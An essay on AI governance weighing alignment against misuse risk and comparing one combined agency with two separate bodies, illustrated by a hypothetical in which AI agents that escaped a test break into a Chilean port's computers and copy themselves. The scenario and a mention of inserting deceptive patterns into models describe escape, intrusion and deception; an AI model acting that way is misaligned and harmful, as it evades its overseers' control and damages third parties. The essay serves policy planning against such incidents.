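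*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a similar conflict over AI that is better than people at virtually every mental task. Such a system might take power from humanity if it were misaligned, but if it did exactly what its operators wanted, a dictator could use it to take power. Alignment makes misuse easier because a long plan to seize power would fail if the system did not reliably follow it.

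They do not think this conflict is inevitable. A system aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect would not help a dictator. But in practice, whoever controls a model can often use the same alignment methods to give it different aims. For example, researchers can strengthen a pattern inside a model that they associate with honesty, or insert one that makes it more deceptive. Methods for making models resist hostile instructions, or for containing a model whatever its aims, seem less likely to help a criminal.

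Most public policies do not force a choice between reducing misuse and preventing loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect outside risk assessments, clearer liability, customer checks and slower races to reduce at least one of these dangers without increasing the other. Two possible exceptions are large increases in funding for alignment research and decisions about publishing model weights. Published weights help both safety researchers and criminals, and they can keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The argument is partly speculative because it concerns systems that do not exist, and it covers only some alignment methods.

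Suppose publishing a new alignment method would cut the yearly chance of a loss-of-control disaster from 2% to 1%, but raise the chance of an equally bad misuse disaster from 1% to 1.5%. The total risk would fall from about 3% to 2.5%. A body responsible only for misuse would oppose publication, and if it had a veto, the total would stay at about 3%. A combined agency could approve the method because it would consider both risks.

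But an agency that weighs two aims in private may neglect one of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that it put promotion first, and Congress split it up in 1974. Two bodies with opposing duties would at least make the disagreement visible. Few decisions involve a real trade-off between the two aims, so the need to settle those trade-offs is a weak reason to merge everything else. For those decisions, the safety and security staffs could each publish an estimate, as far as secrecy allowed, and a council of governments could decide between them.

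### The first days of an unexplained attack

Suppose AI agents using an American company's model break into the computers of a port operator in Chile and start copying cargo records. They might be working for a smuggler with a stolen account or a foreign intelligence service, or they might have escaped from a test.

A single agency could handle both misuse by states and loss of control. Alternatively, a security body could investigate attacks, while a separate safety body collects confidential reports but can't punish anyone.

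| Day | One agency | Two bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The port calls the agency. Its staff find that the developer reported a sandbox escape the week before, and they contact the company. | The port reports a crime to the security body, which cannot see the developer's confidential report. |
| Tuesday | The developer's lawyers fear an accusation and release only a summary of the logs. | Security staff look for a human attacker and ask cloud companies who rented the servers. |
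| Wednesday | Some staff want to watch the agents to see who gives them orders, and others want to stop them. The director orders a shutdown. | The two bodies compare notes. The developer gives the safety body its full logs, but the bodies disagree about whether to stop the agents. |
| Friday | Staff still do not know whether a person was involved, and negotiate for the missing logs. | The agents have stopped, and the logs show that they escaped from a test without human orders. |

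The single agency acts sooner but takes longer to learn the cause than the two bodies do. Acting quickly matters more at the beginning. If the agents were copying themselves and their number doubled every 12 hours, a two-day delay would leave 16 times as many copies to find. The full logs matter more later, when other developers need to know how to prevent the same escape.

If the logs instead showed that a smuggler had hired the agents, the single agency could keep the same team on the case. Under separate bodies, the safety body would have to pass the case to the security body, and might have to withhold what engineers had told it in confidence.

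American investigators faced a similar problem in July 1996, when TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and restricted the safety board's access to witnesses. After 16 months, the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a crime. The board later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault.

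In 2000 Congress set a clearer rule. The safety board leads the investigation unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime. In that case the FBI takes the lead, but the board can continue its own work. An international version for AI could begin with a joint duty desk that receives every alarm and can ask cloud companies to isolate the agents at once. Safety investigators would then lead until there was good evidence that a person had directed the agents. The security body would get the technical evidence, such as server logs, but not the confidential interviews. Governments would have to agree on this division before an attack, because once one began, each would want the rule that protected its own companies or spies.
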